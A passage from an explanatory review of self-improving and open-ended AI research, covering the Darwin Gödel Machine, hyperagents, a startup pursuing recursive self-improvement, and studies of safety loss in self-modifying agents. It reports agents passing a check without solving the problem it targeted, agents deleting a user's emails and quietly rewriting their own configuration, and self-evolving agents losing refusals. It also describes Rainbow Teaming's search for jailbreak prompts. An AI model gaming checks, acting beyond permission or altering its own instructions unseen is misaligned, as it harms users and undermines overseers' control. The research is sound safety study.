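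Clune's last concern is that the simulated agents might suffer. Evolution caused enormous animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and he sees no good reason to assume that complex artificial agents could never feel pain. He asks whether it would be ethical to run an algorithm that creates such suffering, and whether to ban research on such algorithms. He knows that many colleagues would dismiss this concern as science fiction.

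Clune published anyway and called for more people to work on AI-GAs. He believes technology generally does more good than harm, though he allows that this one could be an exception. He also thinks society can prepare better if the risks are public, and that if AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI, people will pursue them regardless. He reports that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish. He urged researchers to do safety work specific to AI-GAs, ideally alongside their own research.

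### Language models and the Darwin Gödel Machine

The original idea was to start from scratch, although Clune suggested that an environment generator could speed things up by drawing on videos and textbooks from the internet. Language models made a much bigger shortcut possible. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this shift to systems such as Evolution through Large Models (2023), in which a language model trained on code makes the mutations. The model can propose sensible edits, whereas random ones usually break a program. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues, including Clune, went further with the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. In 2019 Clune had listed text generation among the tasks that would never suddenly yield a sentient machine, however much computing power went into it, but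 his later work on AI-GAs builds on models trained to generate text.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent can edit this code, but the model never changes. Each iteration has four steps.

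1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

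After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had improved their tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. These changes also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

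As novelty search would suggest, the archive helped by preserving agents that scored lower than their parents but led to better descendants. This happened twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent, or that kept using the original agent to make the changes, did worse. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes, and found no evidence of malicious behaviour. However, some agents passed a check without solving the problem it was meant to detect.

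This system is still far from the AI-GA that Clune proposed in 2019. People chose the tasks, so the system generated no environments. The rules for choosing parents were fixed, and the system relied mostly on a language model that came from what Clune would call the manual path. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will also retrain the model and generate new tasks, though a run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

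Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses another limit, which is that the Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its tasks and its self-modification are both programming. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. A hyperagent therefore has one part that does the task and another that makes modifications, and it can rewrite both.

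They tested this on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on writing reward functions to train a four-legged robot. The scores below are medians over five runs on tasks kept back for testing.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
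| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with a fixed modifying part | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The gain on paper review looks larger than it is, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. More interestingly, the ability to improve carried over to new work. When hyperagents from these two tasks had to produce agents to grade mathematics solutions, they made substantial progress within 50 iterations, while the original modifying part made almost none. The hyperagents had learned habits such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. Zhang and colleagues say that the results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

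### Recursive Superintelligence

In May 2026 a company called Recursive Superintelligence announced $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It aims to build AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation", starting with AI research and moving on to other sciences. GV, one of the two lead investors, names Clune among the co-founders in its post *Recursive Superintelligence*. Like his 2019 paper, the post cites biology as proof that the approach can work. The company had fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

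Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports the company's first results, on three benchmarks. In one, the task is to train the best small language model possible on a small computing budget, scored by how well it predicts text. The company's system lowered the best previous score from 0.9372 to 0.9109 (lower is better), equivalent to reaching the same performance 1.3 times faster. This is a real advance in AI research by an automated system. But Recursive chose these tasks because they have clear metrics and evaluators that it can harden against cheating, so they test directed search more than open-ended invention.

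In July Recursive signed a $410 million agreement for computing power. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, predicts that the system's advantage "will compound" as it runs autonomously. Neither the benchmark gain nor the hyperagent experiments show this yet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related benchmark, opens by saying that convincing evaluations of autonomous research are still lacking.

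### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

In his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains why he co-founded the company. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance. He calls the risks tremendous but thinks the benefits will outweigh them, and he says open-ended methods can help make AI safer. But his response to people who think nobody should build such systems depends on his claim that humanity will inevitably build them, and that the best he can do is help it go well.

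In 2019 Clune made this argument only on the condition that AI-GAs were the fastest path, but by 2026 he had dropped that condition. In 2019 he also struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to. This historical evidence is weaker than it sounds, because technologies that people chose not to develop are hard to think of.

Even if someone will eventually build self-improving AI, the timing is still open. In his 2019 paper, Clune complained that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs and asked for much more investment. If investment affects the timing, a company with $650 million may make the technology arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. Others in the industry think the pace is a matter of choice. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development and gave recursive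 self-improvement as one reason.

It also leaves open what kind of self-improving AI people will build. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". That is an objection to removing people from the process, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine ran under human oversight, on tasks that people had set. Someone can therefore accept that systems like it are bound to appear and still try to prevent fully autonomous ones.

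In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the idea speculative and asks what the "self" refers to. The question is fair for systems that edit the code around a language model but cannot change the model. Salvaggio also discusses an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is roughly right, AI is already speeding up AI development, which supports Clune's view that some form of self-improvement is coming. But AI that helps a company's staff write code is still far from an algorithm that produces general AI by itself.

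Clune's conclusion therefore also assumes that his participation reduces the danger more than it speeds its arrival. He promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as needed, but he names no result that would make the company slow down or stop. His most concrete support for the assumption is earlier work in which he and colleagues used open-ended search to find surprising failures in leading AI models so that developers could fix them.

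## Can open-ended training be kept safe?

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote the first paper on how open-ended search relates to AI safety research, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, without losing the creativity that makes the search worth running.

### Three levels of objectives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels, and safety problems can arise when any two of them differ.

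- The ideal objective is what the designer wants from the process, safety included.
- The explicit incentive is the selection pressure or reward that the designer actually builds in.
- The agent incentive is what a trained agent itself comes to pursue.

In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is closer to a guess about what will lead to good results. A researcher who wants general intelligence might reward survival, because selection for survival led to intelligence in evolution.

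In hide-and-seek, the ideal objective was roughly for agents to learn skills useful to humans, such as using tools. The explicit incentive rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Box surfing and trapping the seekers in a corner are examples of the gap between the objective and the incentive, because both earned the reward in ways the researchers had not intended.

The agents' own incentives are harder to establish. A hider that locks every box may be trying to stay hidden, or it may just have learned to lock boxes. Both lead to the same behaviour in the training arena, so telling them apart would require testing the hider in an arena where locking boxes leaves it exposed. Human hunger shows how the difference can matter. It encouraged our ancestors to eat enough, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or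 drug addiction than from starvation.

### The argument from evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between the explicit incentive and the agent's incentive, which AI safety researchers usually treat as a danger, was fortunate in human evolution. They treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet it produced humans, who use birth control, question their own desires, and care about love, justice and creativity. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate most of these as inefficient. If nearly everything of moral worth comes from going beyond the incentive that produced us, the designers of an open-ended search may want its agents to do the same.

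An AI that outgrew its incentives, as humans outgrew evolution's, would avoid one well-known failure, in which a superintelligent AI pursues a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, and never questions it. But this argument judges the outcome by human values, which themselves came from outgrowing evolution's incentive. The AI could end up with values that people find just as alien. Ecoffet and colleagues say that agents may be more likely to reach human moral judgements if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective ethical facts to discover. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist.

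### Evidence on steering

Breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which Ecoffet and colleagues take as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process. Other interventions in nature have backfired. Cane toads caused ecological havoc in Australia without reducing the problem they were meant to solve, and "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production.

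These cases are compatible because the fox breeders could see the trait they wanted and choose which animals reproduced, while nobody had that control over the toads after their release. This suggests that steering works best before release and for traits that are easy to see. An AI's incentives may not be as easy to see as tameness in a fox. Selection can also produce agents that pass the test without having the desired trait, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

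Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations" and propose experiments instead.

- Run a search for a fixed period, then fork it into several copies with different random seeds and see how far they diverge. If every copy of a hide-and-seek run went on to discover box surfing, researchers could use copies to forecast what the original would do.
- Train a controller that receives an exact ideal objective and chooses explicit incentives to achieve it. This would test whether steering is possible even when there is no doubt about the goal.
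- Have novelty search find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall.
- Move POET's walkers to a simulator with slightly different physics, as a cheap substitute for testing them in the real world.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in issue #115 of the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2020. He thought the problems were reasonable ones to work on, but expected the work to look very similar to that needed for AI built with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. In his view, the problems were the same, with only "differences in difficulty". Hide-and-seek supports this, since it used deep reinforcement learning with a fixed reward and all three levels still apply to it. Shah was most interested in how environments shape agents, for example what an environment must be like for agents trained in it to become risk-averse.

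### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues disagree with Shah. In their position paper, first posted in 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Sheth and colleagues argue that the challenges of open-ended AI differ qualitatively from those of systems with a bounded task. They list seven risks:

- Nobody can foresee which later outputs will be harmful.
- Guidance that suited the system at first stops working as the system and its environment change.
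- The system's values can drift after people have checked them.
- Researchers struggle to reproduce a run or trace the cause of a result.
- Long runs can use a lot of resources for little return. FunSearch, a system that searches for useful programs, needed about a million iterations to find a new heuristic for packing items into bins.
- Discoveries may arrive faster than society can understand or govern them.
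- Designers have to trade off speed, novelty and safety.

Their examples come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One agent began deleting a user's emails after a routine that shortens its working memory dropped an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Both failures involved agents that keep or rewrite their own instructions, though neither agent was fully open-ended.

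The formal argument starts from Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning at time t will always find some later artifacts harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower prediction error means a higher predicted probability, and conclude that

$$\forall t<t'\ \exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_t(A_{t'})] > \mathbb{E}[P_t(A_{t^*})]$$

where P_t(A) is the probability that the observer's knowledge at time t assigns to artifact A. This step is not quite valid, because averaging errors and averaging probabilities can give different rankings. Take the negative logarithm of the probability as the error, which is a standard choice. If the observer always gives the artifact that appears a probability of 0.5, the average error is 0.69. If the probability is 0.99 four times out of five and 0.001 otherwise, the average error rises to 1.39, but the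 average probability rises too, to 0.79. Little depends on this, because the argument needs only the novelty condition itself.

The argument works well against relying on a single safety check. A check depends on what the observer knows at the time, and the system will later produce things that this knowledge predicts less well. But unpredictable output need not be harmful. A program that invented ever stranger melodies could meet Hughes and colleagues' two conditions, novelty and learnability, without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues concede that these conditions alone do not imply misalignment, which also depends on human values.

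Learnability helps an observer who keeps watching, but it doesn't limit the observer's error. Suppose the error in predicting artifact T at time t is T − t. This error is larger for later artifacts and shrinks as the observer sees more, so both conditions hold, and the error for the next artifact is always 1. If the error is instead T − t/2, both conditions still hold, but the error for the next artifact is 1 + t/2, which keeps growing even though the observer keeps learning. At time 100 it is 51.

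The first case also shows that a system can remain open-ended without surprising an attentive observer by more than a fixed amount. Sheth and colleagues propose something similar, a novelty budget that limits how much successive artifacts may differ. They also suggest continuous, layered oversight, in which lightweight monitors screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable supervisors.

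### Is there a trade-off?

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They assert this without deriving it from their definitions. As evidence, they cite OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days and whose registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety fell behind in one fast-growing project, but not that it had to, or that better tools could not improve all three at once.

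Sheth and colleagues also answer three opposing views. The first is that cooperation may emerge by itself and make explicit constraints unnecessary. They reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not carry over to long, weakly constrained runs, and that groups can also amplify failures. Hide-and-seek gives another reason for doubt, because the hiders cooperated with one another but trapped the other team when they had food to protect.

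Another objection is that constraints may fail or may slow valuable research. Sheth and colleagues answer that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This addresses the concern about slowing research better than the concern about enforcement. If no constraint works, analysis can still identify a danger, but the only remedy left may be not to deploy the system.

The third view is that open-ended methods make AI more robust. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but argue that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict.

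### Open-ended search as a safety test

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that get harmful answers from a language model. It sorts the prompts into a grid, with the type of harm on one axis and the style of attack on another. The program takes a prompt from one cell and rewrites it to suit another. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for hacking, so one successful attack can lead to another. The variety of prompts is also useful for safety training, which needs examples of many kinds of attack. However, people choose the categories in advance, so the search cannot reveal a type of harm that nobody listed.

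In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) removed that restriction. A "scientist" language model invents tasks for a "subject" model and keeps those that are interestingly different from earlier ones. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. People judged 92.2% of the tasks valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human scores (an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though less so on very difficult tasks.

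Runs with different random seeds found similar sets of tasks. This is encouraging for the forking experiment, although all the runs explored the same fixed model. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the proposed tasks were still new, so the search had not found everything GPT-4o could do. The results are good evidence that open-ended search can uncover failures people would miss. But most of these tasks tested ordinary abilities, and the experiment does not show whether such testing can keep up with a changing system.

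### Measuring safety in agents that modify themselves

Since 2025, several groups have measured how safe agents remain when they change themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that retrained their model, stored memories, created tools or reorganised their workflow. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, put small models through 500 steps of self-training, using Absolute Zero and a second method. The table gives some of the results.

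| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow tuned on coding tasks | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory from harmless web tasks | GPT-4o | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
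| Memory from harmless web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Model weights | Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests refused | 99.0% | 69.9% | Liu and colleagues |

Refusals can fall by more than harm rises. In the first row, refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of requests that led to harmful code rose by 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

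Zhao and colleagues tested why harmless memories have this effect. When they replaced the memories with instructions of equal length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful tasks, close to its original 37%, so the longer prompt did not explain the effect. The memories mostly showed how to complete tasks, with few or no examples of when to refuse. In the other experiment, the new workflow produced three answers and combined them, which favoured the most detailed answer even when the detail made it more harmful.

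Safety can also fall suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that behaved well until about round 60, then began giving refunds too readily. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. A check at round 50 would have missed this change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a constant 1% loss of safety per generation would add up to about 40% after 50 generations, but the measured declines are not this steady. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most of the loss came in the first 200 steps.

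To show that self-modification causes safety failures, researchers need to compare self-modifying agents with agents that don't change. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same personal-assistant tasks and let only one agent in each pair modify itself. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the others failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the self-modifying agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests, the self-modifying agents failed 32% and the others failed 24%. Self-modification also made the agents more useful, raising task completion in the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

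*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the argument against relying on a single check. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs that check permissions, to make them faster. A program might, for instance, store an earlier permission instead of checking again. After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that someone could revoke a permission elsewhere in the system. Of 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed every earlier test, 22 became unsafe, while the original, slower programs stayed correct. The programs failed because their environment changed, not because they behaved differently, so a safety check can become outdated even if the system stays the same.

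Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for managing its archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the old test scores kept an unsafe program in use even though the archive contained a correct one. Once the tests were rerun, all 48 runs passed the original test suite, but 3 still failed an independent set of tests.

### What protection costs

Simple fixes recover part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests help, but also make agents refuse harmless ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of updates that made the agent less capable, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. The safeguards made the system more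 cautious but no better at telling good updates from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues did better by identifying the fewer than 2% of the model's internal features that cause refusals, and penalising changes to them during training. The model still refused over 95% of harmful requests and gained about as much ability as it did with unrestricted training, but it also refused up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives two different values for the strength of the penalty, so it is unclear whether these figures all come from the same setup. In a further experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fully testing every new program led to correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests. How much performance is lost by making training safer therefore depends heavily on the method, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off.

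These experiments also lend some support to Shah's view. Most of the agents were improving at set tasks, so the safety loss did not require open-ended search. Das and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. Self-modifying agents also keep changing after release, often without anyone reviewing the changes.

The more successful remedies still depended on something people supplied, such as correct permission rules or a safe model to start from. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes without human input. For now, developers rely heavily on containment. The self-improving coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) ran in isolated containers without network access, but the developers did no dedicated safety audit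 of the evolved agents.
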